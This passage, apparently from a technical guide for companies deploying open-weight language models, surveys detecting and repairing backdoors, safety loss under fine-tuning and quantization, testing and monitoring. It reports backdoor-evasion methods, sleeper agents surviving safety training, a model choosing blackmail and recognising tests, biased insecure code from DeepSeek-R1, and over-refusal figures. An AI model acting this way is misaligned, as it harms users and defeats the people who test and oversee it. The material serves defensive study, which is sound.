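An integrator who knows which bad behaviour to look for can search for prompts that cause it. Hughes and colleagues tried about 24,000 tokens, one at a time, on models with planted triggers and 1 to 70 billion weights, and ranked the tokens by how often each produced the bad behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. Some of the misses occurred because the backdoor barely worked. But the researchers had added the trigger to the list of tokens to test, which an integrator could not do for a phrase it had never seen.

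Automated searches that built up a prompt step by step found ordinary jailbreaks but never the trigger. Hughes and colleagues suggest that a model with unusually many jailbreaks deserves suspicion even if no one finds the trigger. This evidence is weaker for integrators, because harmless fine-tuning often makes a model easier to jailbreak.

### Comparing a derivative with its original

The retailer can also compare the software firm's derivative with the public instruct model. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested several ways of doing this on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. Their best method starts with

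ΔW = W_derivative − W_original

for each layer. It finds the main directions in which this difference pushes the model's activations, then estimates which words each direction makes more likely. If someone had trained a model to bring up whales, "whale" should appear near the top of the list.

The method ranked a word naming the backdoor among its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. The researchers knew which word to look for, but an auditor would have to notice it among lists of unrelated words from many layers, so this result does not amount to detecting 11 of 12 backdoors.

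An attacker could also hide a backdoor from the comparison. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained some backdoored models to match the original on prompts without the trigger. This defeated methods that compare activations or outputs but hardly affected the best weight-based method. Reordering the model's internal units, or training only certain layers, had the opposite effect. No single method withstood both kinds of evasion, so an auditor would need to use at least two.

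False alarms are a problem here as well. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One method ranked the trigger just as highly in these models, because it detected which inputs a model had learned to recognize, not how it would respond to them. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector that wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the scores removed these false alarms, and the detector still caught every backdoored model. The retailer may not know the software firm's learning rate, so it can't assume that a published threshold suits its derivative.

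Comparing a derivative model's weights with the original's also requires a clean original. If the upstream developer's model already contains the backdoor, the backdoor won't show up in the difference between the two sets of weights.

### Repair after a backdoor has appeared

Two repair methods start from a failure that someone has already caught. One is *Mudjacking* (Liu, Reiter and Gong, 2024), designed for models that turn text or images into lists of numbers for a separate classifier. It needs one input that a trigger caused the classifier to misclassify, a similar input that it classified correctly, and a set of clean examples. It finds the words or pixels that caused the error and adjusts the underlying model so that they no longer cause it. Repairing only the classifier was not enough, because the numbers it received were already wrong.

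Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Patcher*, address language models that answer harmful requests when a trigger is present. Patcher needs the model's weights, one prompt with its unsafe answer, and 300 clean examples, half of them harmful requests and half harmless. It gives each token i in the prompt a score

Sᵢ = ‖∂L/∂eᵢ‖,

where eᵢ is the list of numbers that represents the token and L is low when the unsafe answer is likely. A high score means that a small change to the token would strongly affect that answer. Patcher treats the high-scoring tokens as the trigger, inserts them into other harmful requests and trains the model to refuse. It also penalises changes to the model's other behaviour.

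Gao and colleagues tested five kinds of backdoor, each with four ordinary tasks. The table shows how often the triggered attack succeeded across the 20 combinations.

| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 91% | 97% | 99% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78% | 95% | 99% |
| Mudjacking | 10% | 59% | 97% |
| Patcher | 0% | 1% | 5% |

Patcher reduced task accuracy by 1 to 5 points. Mudjacking's results were weaker partly because it was not designed for chatbots. The poisoning was also very heavy, as half of the tuning data was harmful examples, and the models had only 7 or 8 billion weights.

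The hard part for the retailer is getting the first example. A customer who hits the trigger by accident might report the answer, but an attacker who knows the trigger would not. The retailer's logs may be its only evidence, so it has good reason to keep the full prompt whenever a filter catches a seriously harmful answer.

Repairs that need no example have mixed results. Hughes and colleagues tried pruning, on the theory that a backdoor occupies a smaller part of the model than general abilities do. Removing half of the attention heads cut compliance with triggered harmful requests from about 21% to 10%, but the models kept only about three-quarters of their general-knowledge score. Pruning worked worse on backdoors that made a model's tone hostile. When the researchers removed 90% of the weights, hostile answers became more common and the models lost nearly all their general knowledge.

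### Insecure code from DeepSeek-R1

Some flaws resemble backdoors but may be unintentional. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned subjects politically sensitive in China.

The American security company wrote 50 programming tasks and combined each with 121 descriptions of the customer, such as "for a financial institution based in Tibet". It sent each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. An AI judge rated the security of the code. The descriptions were irrelevant to the tasks, so they should not have affected the ratings.

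R1 produced vulnerable code in 27.2% of cases when the prompt described the code as being for an industrial control system in Tibet, compared with 19% without such a description. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code. In a follow-up, CrowdStrike repeatedly asked R1 for a website for a Uyghur community. One version had password storage and an administrator's page but no working login check, so anyone could open that page. Requests for a football fan club's site produced less serious flaws.

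CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write bad code for these groups. It suggests emergent misalignment as the cause. Training the model to follow government positions may also have taught it to associate the groups with bad things, and this association may have affected its code. R1's refusals are consistent with that explanation but don't prove it. The model declined to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning the whole program in its reasoning trace. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights without a host's filters, so the refusals came from the model itself.

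Chance could explain some of the differences. The Tibet figure rests on 250 answers to 50 tasks, and with 121 descriptions, about six would pass the usual test of statistical significance by chance. But chance would not concentrate the differences in politically related groups, so it probably can't explain the whole pattern. The judge may also have made errors. Its judgements of which code was vulnerable matched a human's in 91% of 85 sampled answers, but this check does not show whether the political subject affected its ratings.

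These biases also seem to pass from one model to another through training. A version of Llama that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers showed the same biases, often more strongly. An integrator could therefore inherit them from a model whose name suggests it is American.

A backdoor scanner would probably miss this flaw. Microsoft's scanner flags a model only if a phrase at least doubles its rate of insecure code, whereas the Tibet description raised R1's rate by 43%. A charity that works with Uyghur refugees would do better to run its usual coding tasks with and without its name and purpose in the instructions. It could then leave out details that the model doesn't need and scan the code for security flaws, whatever their cause.

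### What activations can reveal

An integrator can also look for hidden behaviour in the model's activations. The simplest tool is the kind of probe that some filter systems use as a first check. It calculates

s = w · a + b,

where a is the model's activation, w is a direction learned from examples, and b is a constant. A high score s suggests that the model is about to do whatever the examples represented.

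In laboratory tests on sleeper agents, probes distinguished normal behaviour from imminent misbehaviour with an AUROC above 99%, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). AUROC is the chance that a random bad case scores higher than a random normal one. Some of these probes were trained on general pairs of contrasting examples that did not contain the trigger, so a company might catch a backdoor as it activates without first finding the trigger.

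The retailer would still need some idea of what to look for, and prompts that trigger the behaviour, to test whether the probe works. A probe built to detect answers that reveal customer data might miss a backdoor that makes the model approve false refunds.

An integrator who can detect a behaviour may still be unable to switch it off. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German when given a trigger. It used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break an activation into many separate features. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the language switch. Removing certain other features did suppress it. An integrator therefore has to test separately whether removing a feature suppresses the behaviour, because the features that detect it well may be the wrong ones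 to edit.

Activations can occasionally reveal something like an intention. Petrowitsch and colleagues report that Gurnee and colleagues took a model trained to write malicious code, gave it prompts that brought out this behaviour, and translated its activations into words, which included "secretly" and "trick". This is useful for investigating a known problem, but it is far from a general check for deception.

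### Whether retraining removes a tendency

Unwanted tendencies also include flattery, deception and resistance to shutdown. Retraining may remove a tendency, or it may only teach the model to behave well in situations like those in the training data.

The sleeper agents are the clearest evidence for the second possibility, since they passed ordinary tests after safety training and still responded to the trigger. Similarly, knowledge that unlearning seemed to have removed often returned after unrelated fine-tuning. However, specialised training has reduced backdoors without using knowledge of the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes one such method, targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's activations during training to bring out bad behaviour that no available prompt would produce. Retraining can therefore reduce hidden tendencies, at least in test models,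 but the researchers could confirm this only because they knew the trigger and could try it afterwards.

An integrator can check a repair if it can recreate the conditions in which the flaw appears. Flattery is often easy to test this way. The retailer could ask whether a tall bookcase needs fixing to the wall, then ask again as a customer who is sure it doesn't. If the answer changes to please the customer, the retailer can retrain the assistant and test it with new questions of the same kind. Some deception can also be checked. When the assistant tells a customer a refund went through, ordinary software can compare that statement with the payment record.

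A tendency to resist shutdown is harder to check, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, as DeepSeek V4 Pro often seemed to do. A backdoor with an unknown trigger is even harder to check for. If 1,000 independent tests find no failure, the failure rate on similar prompts is probably below 0.3%, but the tests give no information about a trigger phrase that none of the prompts contained. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 33 trillion three-token triggers, and trying them all at 1,000 a second would take roughly a thousand years.

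For flaws of this kind, limits outside the model, such as the refund cap, give the retailer more dependable protection than retraining does.

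## How can an integrator tell whether a repair still holds?

An integrator can tell only by testing the finished system again after every change. Training on new data, converting the model to a smaller file format or switching to a new base model may undo a repair, and the system's everyday answers will rarely reveal the loss. Testing is also difficult because the results depend on how the integrator runs the model and how many prompts it tries.

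### Further fine-tuning

Suppose the furniture retailer repairs its assistant in March and trains it on new product data in June. Guo and colleagues tested a similar sequence. They gave two instruct models extra safety training, with either 256 or about 10,000 examples, until neither model complied with any request in their harmful test set. Then they fine-tuned the models on harmless Alpaca examples. The table shows attack success rates.

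| Model and extra safety examples | Before tuning | All weights, 100 examples | LoRA, 100 examples | LoRA, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 256 | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 10,000 | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, none | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 256 | 0% | 72.4% | 0.1% | 21.2% |
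| Qwen2.5-7B, 10,000 | 0% | 67.5% | 2.5% | 16.7% |

A perfect score straight after safety training did not predict how long its effects would last. In all three of these comparisons, Llama with 256 extra safety examples ended up less safe than Llama with none. Each figure averages only two runs. These models also had not lost their refusals beforehand, so a repaired derivative might behave differently.

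Refusals were also easy to restore. Ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0% after tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after tuning on 5,000. A repair that doesn't last can still be useful if the company repeats it after each change. Most general scores didn't drop much, but one repaired Llama model lost 10.6 points on a reading test.

Damage can build up over several rounds of tuning. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medical questions, then legal ones, then code. With ordinary LoRA, its safety score, which combines refusal, truthfulness and lack of social bias, fell from 91.4 to 43.6 out of 100. Mixing safety examples into each round kept the score at 64.8. The researchers' own method kept it at 85.2, partly by steering each update away from the directions in the weights that matter most for safety.

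Their method also tests the model on 200 prompts after every round and applies a short repair if the refusal rate falls more than 5% below its starting value. Only 3 of 15 rounds needed the repair, so most of the benefit probably came from the training method. The test took about five minutes, though, and a company could use it without the rest of the method.

Repeated repair may itself degrade a model. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, put a Llama 3.1 model through five rounds of training on harmful answers followed by repair. The repaired versions became gradually less safe, and their general ability declined slightly. Deliberate damage is harsher than ordinary tuning, so the retailer might see less decline. The researchers also found that some repairs made Gemma 2 less safe when it had resisted the damage, which is a good reason to test a model before repairing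 it.

### Quantization

Many companies quantize a model shortly before release. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared refusals and text quality in six models, none much larger than 7 billion weights. Eleven of the quantized versions used AWQ or GPTQ, two common 4-bit methods. In seven of those eleven, the refusal rate on harmful requests was 12 to 68 percentage points lower than in the original model, while text quality held steady or improved. A company that checked only text quality could have approved all seven.

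Quantization can also make a model refuse more. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found that a 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%, but also refused more harmless requests in the same style. A 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B changed in the other direction. It continued with harmful content 24.2% of the time, up from 18.0%, when Kaya supplied the opening words of a harmful answer. The number of bits alone is a poor guide to the risk, because another 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, had no clear effect on either model and shifted refusals by less than 3 points in Kadadekar's tests.

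Another safety property may change more than refusals do. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) found that a 4-bit Qwen3-4B complied with 53.7% of requests involving deception, up from 42.7%. Its compliance with unsafe requests rose only from 14.7% to 19.0%, which could be chance with 300 prompts.

These three studies quantized ordinary released models. Evidence about repaired models comes mainly from work on unlearning, which quantization can undo. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found that models retained an average of 21% of the material they were supposed to forget when run at full precision, and 83% when quantized to 4 bits. Rounding is about 16 times coarser at 4 bits than at 8, according to *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026), so 8 bits should be safer.

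In later results, whether a repair survived quantization depended on the method. *KUDA* (2026) describes a form of unlearning that held at both 8 and 4 bits. In one of the tests in *DurableUn* (2026), two older methods partly failed at 8 bits but not at 4. Perplexity's R1-1776 also regained some of its political refusals at 8 bits, so the higher precision doesn't guarantee that a repair will survive.

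### Merging and new base versions

Merging adds the weight changes from one fine-tuned model to another, which can give a model a new skill without more training. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) merged a maths skill into several instruct models in *When Skills Meet Safety*. On fixed harmful prompts, the attack success rate did not rise for Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen2.5-7B, but it rose from 48% to at least 51% for Mistral-7B, which had weaker safety training.

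The merged Llama and Qwen models looked about equally safe on those prompts. But when the researchers tried several jailbreak templates, attacks succeeded 66% to 76% of the time against Qwen and 22% to 24% against Llama. Qwen had been vulnerable to another automated attack before the merge, so much of the weakness probably predated it. A test of only fixed, plain requests would have missed the problem both before and after the merge.

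Merging an instruct model back towards its base version is riskier, because the base version lacks the safety training. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports that such merging lowered scores on a toxicity test to around the base model's level. Neither merging study started from a repaired model.

A repair can be lost entirely when the integrator moves to a new base version. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) explain in *Heirloom* that an adapter made for Qwen3 won't load on Qwen3.5, which has fewer layers and a different structure. When they copied an adapter to an update with the same structure, it loaded but was 7.2 points less accurate at tagging films and got 23% of the previously correct answers wrong.

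No published experiment seems to have tried this with a safety repair. *SafeGene* (2026) offers a safety adapter that a company can recalibrate for each newly tuned model in a family, but a new generation changes the model more than tuning does. The retailer should expect to redo its repair, starting from the new instruct model.

### Change, repair, test, release

The safest order is to make every planned change, repair the model, test it and then release it. Quantization complicates this because it usually comes last. The retailer could use a method such as Q-realign, which repairs the model while quantizing it. Otherwise it has to test the quantized file, even if the full-precision version has already passed.

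The retailer has to repeat the repair and the test after any later change to the weights, even if the change is only a new adapter for the Christmas range. It also needs to keep the last approved version to compare with the new one. *SafeTune* (2026), a library with public source code, combines repair methods, safety tests and guardrails, which could spare a company from assembling them itself.

### The Kimi K3 audit

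The same model can score very differently depending on how a company runs it. In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) tested Kimi K3 in two configurations for the auditor Anzen Research.

| | Moonshot's own service | Weights hosted by Together |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before the answer | On | Off |
| Host's filter | On | None |
| Honesty score (0 to 1) | 0.94 | 0.508 |
| Chose blackmail in a fictional scenario | 4% | 22–26% |
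| Refused or blocked harmless prompts | 70% | 4% |

The honesty test gives the model an incentive to say something false. Agarwal links the lower score to the missing reasoning, but the host and filter changed at the same time, so the cause can't be isolated from this audit. Separating the effects of the three changes would require testing up to eight combinations. Anzen is a small auditor and the report has only one named author, so the exact figures need confirmation. The over-refusal result is easier to explain because Moonshot's filter returned blank answers to most of the harmless prompts.

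A published score for K3 may not apply to the K3 in an integrator's product. Whatever the cause, the integrator should test the exact configuration it plans to ship, with the same weights file, precision, host, reasoning mode, filter, standing instructions and harness.

The temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token, should match too. Fraser and colleagues found that fine-tuned Llama models were more harmful on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at 0. At 0.7, one model refused a request for racist abuse on one attempt and complied on another, so testing each prompt only once can be misleading.

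### Models that recognise a test

A good test result may not carry over to real use if the model can detect that it is being tested. Agarwal read 100 of K3's reasoning traces and found that the model had identified the scenario as a test in every one. Of these traces, 42 contained the phrase "agentic misalignment", the name of the published test, and 53 mentioned Anthropic, whose researchers created the test.

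Recognising the test didn't always make K3 behave well. On Together's service, it called the blackmail scenario a test in 91% of runs and still chose blackmail in about a quarter. It recognised a scenario about murder in 98% of runs and never chose the harmful action.

How often a model says it is being tested also depends on the test. Agarwal found such remarks in only 1% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's runs, while Concordia AI found signs of awareness in most of that model's unguarded shutdown runs. A model may also recognise a test without saying so, so the absence of such remarks is weak evidence that it didn't recognise the test.

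The retailer can make its tests harder for the model to recognise as tests by basing them on real customer messages, with personal details removed. Well-known public scenarios are a poor choice because the model may have seen them in training. The test should also run through the live product's harness, with a realistic order database and simulated refunds.

### A minimum regression test

A regression test repeats the same checks after each change to detect anything that has stopped working. The test for the retailer's assistant needs at least four parts.

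| Part | Example | A pass |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, plain and as jailbreaks | How can I make a deliberate sofa fire look accidental? | The assistant declines |
| Harmless look-alikes | How do I kill woodworm in an old chair? | The assistant helps |
| Task quality | Can I return a mattress after 20 days? | The answer matches the returns policy |
| Languages served | All of the above in each language | A fluent speaker agrees with the verdicts |

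Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones show whether the model has become too cautious. In one experiment in *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026), a fine-tuned model refused every harmful prompt, but its over-refusal score rose from 2.8 to 15.6. Integrators need separate results for each language, because an average can hide a failure in one, such as R1-1776's weaker maths performance in Chinese.

The retailer should send the same prompts to the old and new versions. If only the new version fails on b prompts and only the old version fails on c, the failure rate has changed by

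(b − c) / n,

where n is the number of prompts. In Kaya's jailbreak test with 400 prompts, only the 4-bit Llama complied with 13 and only the original complied with 54. The rate therefore fell by 41/400, or 10.3 points, with a 95% interval of 6.2 to 14.0. Using a different set of 400 prompts for each version would have given a margin of nearly 7 points either way, instead of about 4.

A few changed answers aren't evidence of damage. Kaya also made 8-bit copies of three models and found that the verdict changed on 3% to 10% of prompts, although the overall rates barely moved. Integrators can test an 8-bit copy of their own model to learn how much their results vary when little has changed.

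Automatic judges need checking too. Kaya's judge model flagged harmful content in 21% of one model's answers, while human labelers flagged it in about 38%. Much of the gap came from answers that the test had cut short. The three judge models in the Safety Direction Adapter study also gave different verdicts most of the time. Kaya checked for judge errors by reading every pair of answers whose verdict had changed, plus a small random sample of the rest. A retailer's staff could manage this.

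### 100 prompts or 1,000

The number of prompts limits what a test can show. The table gives 95% intervals for the true failure rate on similar prompts.

| Observed failure rate | With 100 prompts | With 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0–3.6% | 0–0.4% |
| 4% | 1.1–9.9% | 2.9–5.4% |
| 20% | 12.7–29.2% | 17.6–22.6% |

If the old version fails on 4 of 100 prompts and the new one on 8, the retailer can't be confident that anything has got worse. With 1,000 prompts, a rise from 40 failures to 80 would be unlikely to be due to chance. But dividing 1,000 prompts among ten languages leaves only 100 for each, and splitting those into harmful requests and look-alikes leaves even fewer. A small company might run 1,000 prompts in its main language and use shorter tests in the others to catch large failures.

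These intervals account only for chance in the choice of prompts, not for the judge's errors or the variation between training runs. Another file from the same training recipe may behave differently, so the retailer has to test the file it will release. The intervals also don't apply to an attacker who keeps rewriting a prompt. The retailer should have someone spend a few hours trying to break each major release, and add any successful prompts to the next regression test.

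### Monitoring after release

Live use will include requests that nobody thought to test, so the retailer should log each conversation along with the versions of the model, adapter, filter and standing instructions that produced it. Without the version details, staff may be unable to reproduce a failure or work out which change caused it. Logs also contain personal data, so the retailer needs to limit who can read them and how long it keeps them.

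Customers will report some problems, especially rude answers and refusals that stop them getting help. They are less likely to report an answer that wrongly gave them a refund, so staff also need to read a random sample of conversations. If one conversation in 1,000 goes badly wrong, a sample of 500 has only a 39% chance of including one, and a sample of about 3,000 has a 95% chance. The retailer can find more problems for the same effort by also reading conversations that triggered a filter, ended in a large refund or led to a complaint, but only the random sample gives a fair estimate of how common the problems are.

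A rented model can change without the integrator doing anything, for example if the host starts serving a quantized version. A short weekly regression test could catch this. Changes in the wording of refusals may also give an early warning. Kadadekar measured changes in how refusals began and how long they were, and this identified all ten quantized versions that had lost refusals with little or no loss of text quality. Kadadekar tuned the measure on the same models, so an integrator would have to recalibrate it before relying on it.

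When monitoring finds a serious fault, the quickest remedy is usually to go back to the last approved version. That works only if the retailer has kept the whole configuration and can still run it. If the retailer rents the model, the host may have dropped the old version, so a downloaded copy is a useful precaution. A rollback can't recover money already refunded or private details already disclosed, so the retailer also needs a way to switch off refunds or the whole assistant immediately.

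The retailer can also read the model's reasoning traces, if it runs the model with reasoning on. They may show that the assistant misunderstood a policy or followed an instruction in a customer's message. Software can read the traces first, but it has to process each one in full. In the K3 audit, one AI judge missed 7 and another missed 27 of the 100 traces in which Agarwal had found a remark about being tested, partly because the judges saw shortened versions.

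A model's written reasoning doesn't always show how it reached its answer. Signs of a problem in the reasoning are worth investigating, but their absence is weak evidence that nothing went wrong. When the assistant approves a refund, the retailer should check the order and payment records, whatever reasons the model gave.

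## Do integrators have the skill and computing power to do this?

Most integrators can afford to repair a small model, because the work fits on one or two graphics cards. Only a few big companies can afford to retrain the largest models in full. For other integrators, computing power is often a smaller obstacle than finding staff who can test a model or finding out what its developer did to it.

### Memory for full retraining

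Training keeps several numbers in memory for every weight. In a common set-up, the weight itself takes 2 bytes, its gradient (the correction calculated at each step) another 2, a more precise copy of the weight 4, and two running averages that smooth the corrections 8. The total is 16 bytes, so a model with 7 billion weights needs

7 billion × 16 bytes = 112 GB.

The table applies the same rule to DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3. K3's size comes from James's report for Tom's Hardware (2026). The last two columns cover the weights alone, which a company needs in memory just to run the model. The numbers in brackets are the fewest 80 GB data-centre cards that could hold each amount.

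| Model | Weights | Full retraining | Weights only, 16-bit | Weights only, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small model | 7 billion | 112 GB (2) | 14 GB (1) | 3.5 GB (1) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 10.7 TB (135) | 1.3 TB (17) | 336 GB (5) |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 44.8 TB (560) | 5.6 TB (70) | 1.4 TB (18) |

The cards also have to hold the model's activations, which adds to these figures. Huawei and Zhejiang University used 1,000 chips to retrain R1, probably in part to finish sooner. But the rule can also overestimate the memory needed. Tan and colleagues measured 68.4 GB for full fine-tuning of a 7-billion-weight model, perhaps because they stored some of the numbers less precisely. Even at half the estimate, a company would still need 280 cards for K3.

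### Adapters and small repairs

An adapter costs less to train because the original weights stay fixed. They need no gradients, precise copies or running averages, so only the adapter's own weights take 16 bytes each. With N original weights and A adapter weights, the memory is roughly

2N + 16A bytes.

For the 7-billion-weight model and an adapter 1% of its size, the formula gives about 15 GB. Tan and colleagues measured 28.3 GB, and activations probably account for much of the difference. For K3, the formula gives about 6 TB, which requires at least 76 cards, and nearly all of that memory holds the fixed weights. Using an adapter reduces training time less than it reduces memory, because every training example still has to pass through the whole model.

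Some repairs need less memory than training an adapter. Q-realign works on one layer at a time, so it used only 7.0 GB for a 7-billion-weight model and can run on a consumer graphics card, where the repair took 40 minutes. On the slower card that Tan and colleagues used for most of their tests, it took 1.4 hours, compared with 14.5 hours for the fine-tuning. Panacea, another method in the same comparison, added 33.8 hours because it changes the training process. Tan and colleagues say Q-realign can handle models with up to 30 billion weights on the consumer card, though they tested its effect on safety only up to 9 billion.

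Han and Takahashi could extract a safety direction from a small model in a minute or two because the model only had to process about 6,000 prompts, not generate answers. A variant in which the instruct model answered the prompts and other models labelled the answers took much more preparation.

These times don't apply to the largest models, such as K3, because a company has to load the model into memory before it can extract anything from it. Models of this size generally use only some of their weights for each token, which reduces computation but saves little memory, since the next token may use different weights.

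An integrator also has to keep paying to run the model after repairing it. Training the larger Meta-SecAlign adapter took 56 card-hours. Keeping a 4-bit K3 available on 18 cards would use 432 card-hours a day, almost eight times as much. An integrator with a tight budget may therefore save more by choosing a smaller model than a cheaper repair. The company would also have to test the 4-bit K3 separately.

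Testing can also take more computing power or staff time than the repair. The largest judge model in Han and Takahashi's audit had 27 billion weights, far more than most of the models it was judging. The furniture retailer needs a much smaller test, but its staff have to read some of the answers. If they compare 1,000 answers from the old version with 1,000 from the new one and spend half a minute on each answer, this takes nearly 17 hours.

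### How product teams test

Many teams that build products on language models test them informally. For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners at organisations from start-ups to Fortune 500 companies. The practitioners' testing ranged from "vibe checks", in which someone tries a few prompts and forms an impression, to more systematic evaluation. Some teams collected results but couldn't work out what to fix, because a bad answer might come from the prompt, the document search or the model itself. An integrator that adds an adapter and a filter has two more possible causes to rule out.

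Most of these practitioners accessed their models through a developer's or host's service, and few had tried fine-tuning. The study also covered product quality in general, so it is only indirect evidence about safety repairs. AI coding tools have improved a good deal since the interviews, which took place between February and May 2025. This probably makes test software easier to write, but someone still has to decide which answers are unacceptable.

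Greater resources don't guarantee good testing. Van der Maden and colleagues summarise a study of Microsoft by Nahar and colleagues, based on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses. The study found that teams spent 76.6% of their effort on manual testing and that only 36.3% had proper evaluation mechanisms. A furniture retailer is probably no better equipped to test a model than Microsoft's product teams.

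Wider research on industry practice supports this. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. They found that awareness of the risks had grown and companies were using more toolkits and guidelines, but staff often lacked the expertise, training and organisational support to do the work well, and the tools often didn't fit their particular product. Only two of the studies ran controlled experiments, so this research is better for identifying obstacles than for showing which remedies work. It also focuses heavily on Western companies, and only nine studies included participants from Asia.

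*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) provides some evidence from China, based on interviews with 17 people who did red teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) or worked closely with it. More than half had less than a year's experience. Two worked for independent testing firms, and two on government projects as interns or outside experts. The sample is too small to show how public bodies usually staff this work. The interviews also suggest that subtle risks to vulnerable users can stay hidden until after release, which is a reason to keep testing live products.

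There is even less evidence about small firms and public agencies. *aiXamine* (2025), which introduces a shared testing tool, states that organisations and even government entities often lack the resources or expertise to evaluate models thoroughly. This is plausible, but the tool's developers have a reason to stress the need for it.

It is also unclear how many integrators assume that the upstream developer has already dealt with safety. The practitioners in the 2025 interviews focused on evaluating the whole product, including its interface and document search, more than the model alone. A team could evaluate its product well and never check whether its fine-tuning had weakened the model's refusals.

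### What the documentation leaves out

An integrator that can't do much testing depends more on what the developer has published. The main source is usually the model card, the page that describes a model on a site such as Hugging Face. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026.

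| Documentation | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Model card of any kind | 99.6% |
| Explicit licence | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific fields | 75.2% |
| Acceptable use policy | 21.2% |

The 75.2% figure overstates how much an integrator can learn. Safety sections often give only a general warning, such as "may generate harmful content", and don't describe the tests, the failures or the kinds of attack that worked. Chae and colleagues also searched the cards for words related to particular risks. They found terms about information security for 288 models, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons for 256, and harmful bias for 183. This method counts a passing mention the same as a full set of results, so the share with usable results must be lower.

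A model's popularity doesn't predict how well it is documented. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many of these terms the cards contained. The developer mattered more. Meta and Google generally used more of the terms than Alibaba did for its Qwen models. Alibaba has published a usage policy for Qwen, but the model cards don't mention it.

Model cards also rarely disclose in any standard way whether a developer trained its model on another model's output. Without that information, an integrator can't tell where the model's refusals or political slant came from. R1's coding biases, for example, passed to a version of Llama trained on R1's output.

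Casper and colleagues looked for five kinds of safety work in the model cards and technical reports of widely used models: filtering the training data for safety, training the model to resist tampering, testing it after tampering, releasing it in stages, and making its origin traceable. An integrator could use the same list when choosing a model. For the retailer, the tampering tests would probably be the most useful, since they could show how easily further training weakens the model's safeguards. If the developer hasn't published any, the retailer can run its own trial fine-tuning, but this takes skills that a small company may lack.

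### Help from hosts and shared tools

A host can spread the cost of running K3 across many customers, so the retailer pays only for what it uses. Some hosts also run a customer's adapter on top of a shared model, and many offer filters. Hosting solves most of the hardware problem and some of the skills problem.

But renting gives up some advantages of open weights. A customer that only exchanges text with the model can't extract a safety direction, read activations with a probe or scan the weights for a backdoor unless the host provides a way. The retailer could download the same model and do this work elsewhere, but it would need the hardware it was trying to avoid. It would also have to trust that the host was running the same file at the same precision.

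Sites that host models can also help. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub can use their terms of service to remove models modified for harmful purposes. This makes companies less likely to adopt a deliberately dangerous model by mistake. It does little about a customer-service model that lost its refusals through ordinary fine-tuning, because nobody modified it for a harmful purpose.

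Automated scanning has similar limits. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reports that Guardian, a scanner from the company Protect AI, has helped identify vulnerabilities in thousands of models through its integration with platforms like Hugging Face. Such scanners mainly look for malicious code in a model's files. A clean result means the file is probably safe to open, but it is weak evidence about how the model will answer a harmful request.

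Shared repair tools could save integrators more work. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) points out that the companies that modify models are numerous, varied and growing in number. Few of them can therefore expect individual help from an upstream developer. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) describes a meeting where more than 45 experts mapped the open-source tools and content filters available for deploying open models. Han and Takahashi propose a library with one ready-made safety adapter for each model family. A company would identify its model's family, load the matching adapter, test the result and decide whether to release it.

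With such a library, an integrator would need hardly any computing power to make the repair. The integrator would still have to test the repaired model, because the same adapter helped some models in Han and Takahashi's audit and harmed others. Widespread use of the same tools would also create a shared weakness. If thousands of products relied on one filter, an attack that got past it in one product would probably work in many others, and a faulty update could affect all of them at once.

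### A technology giant, a start-up and a town council

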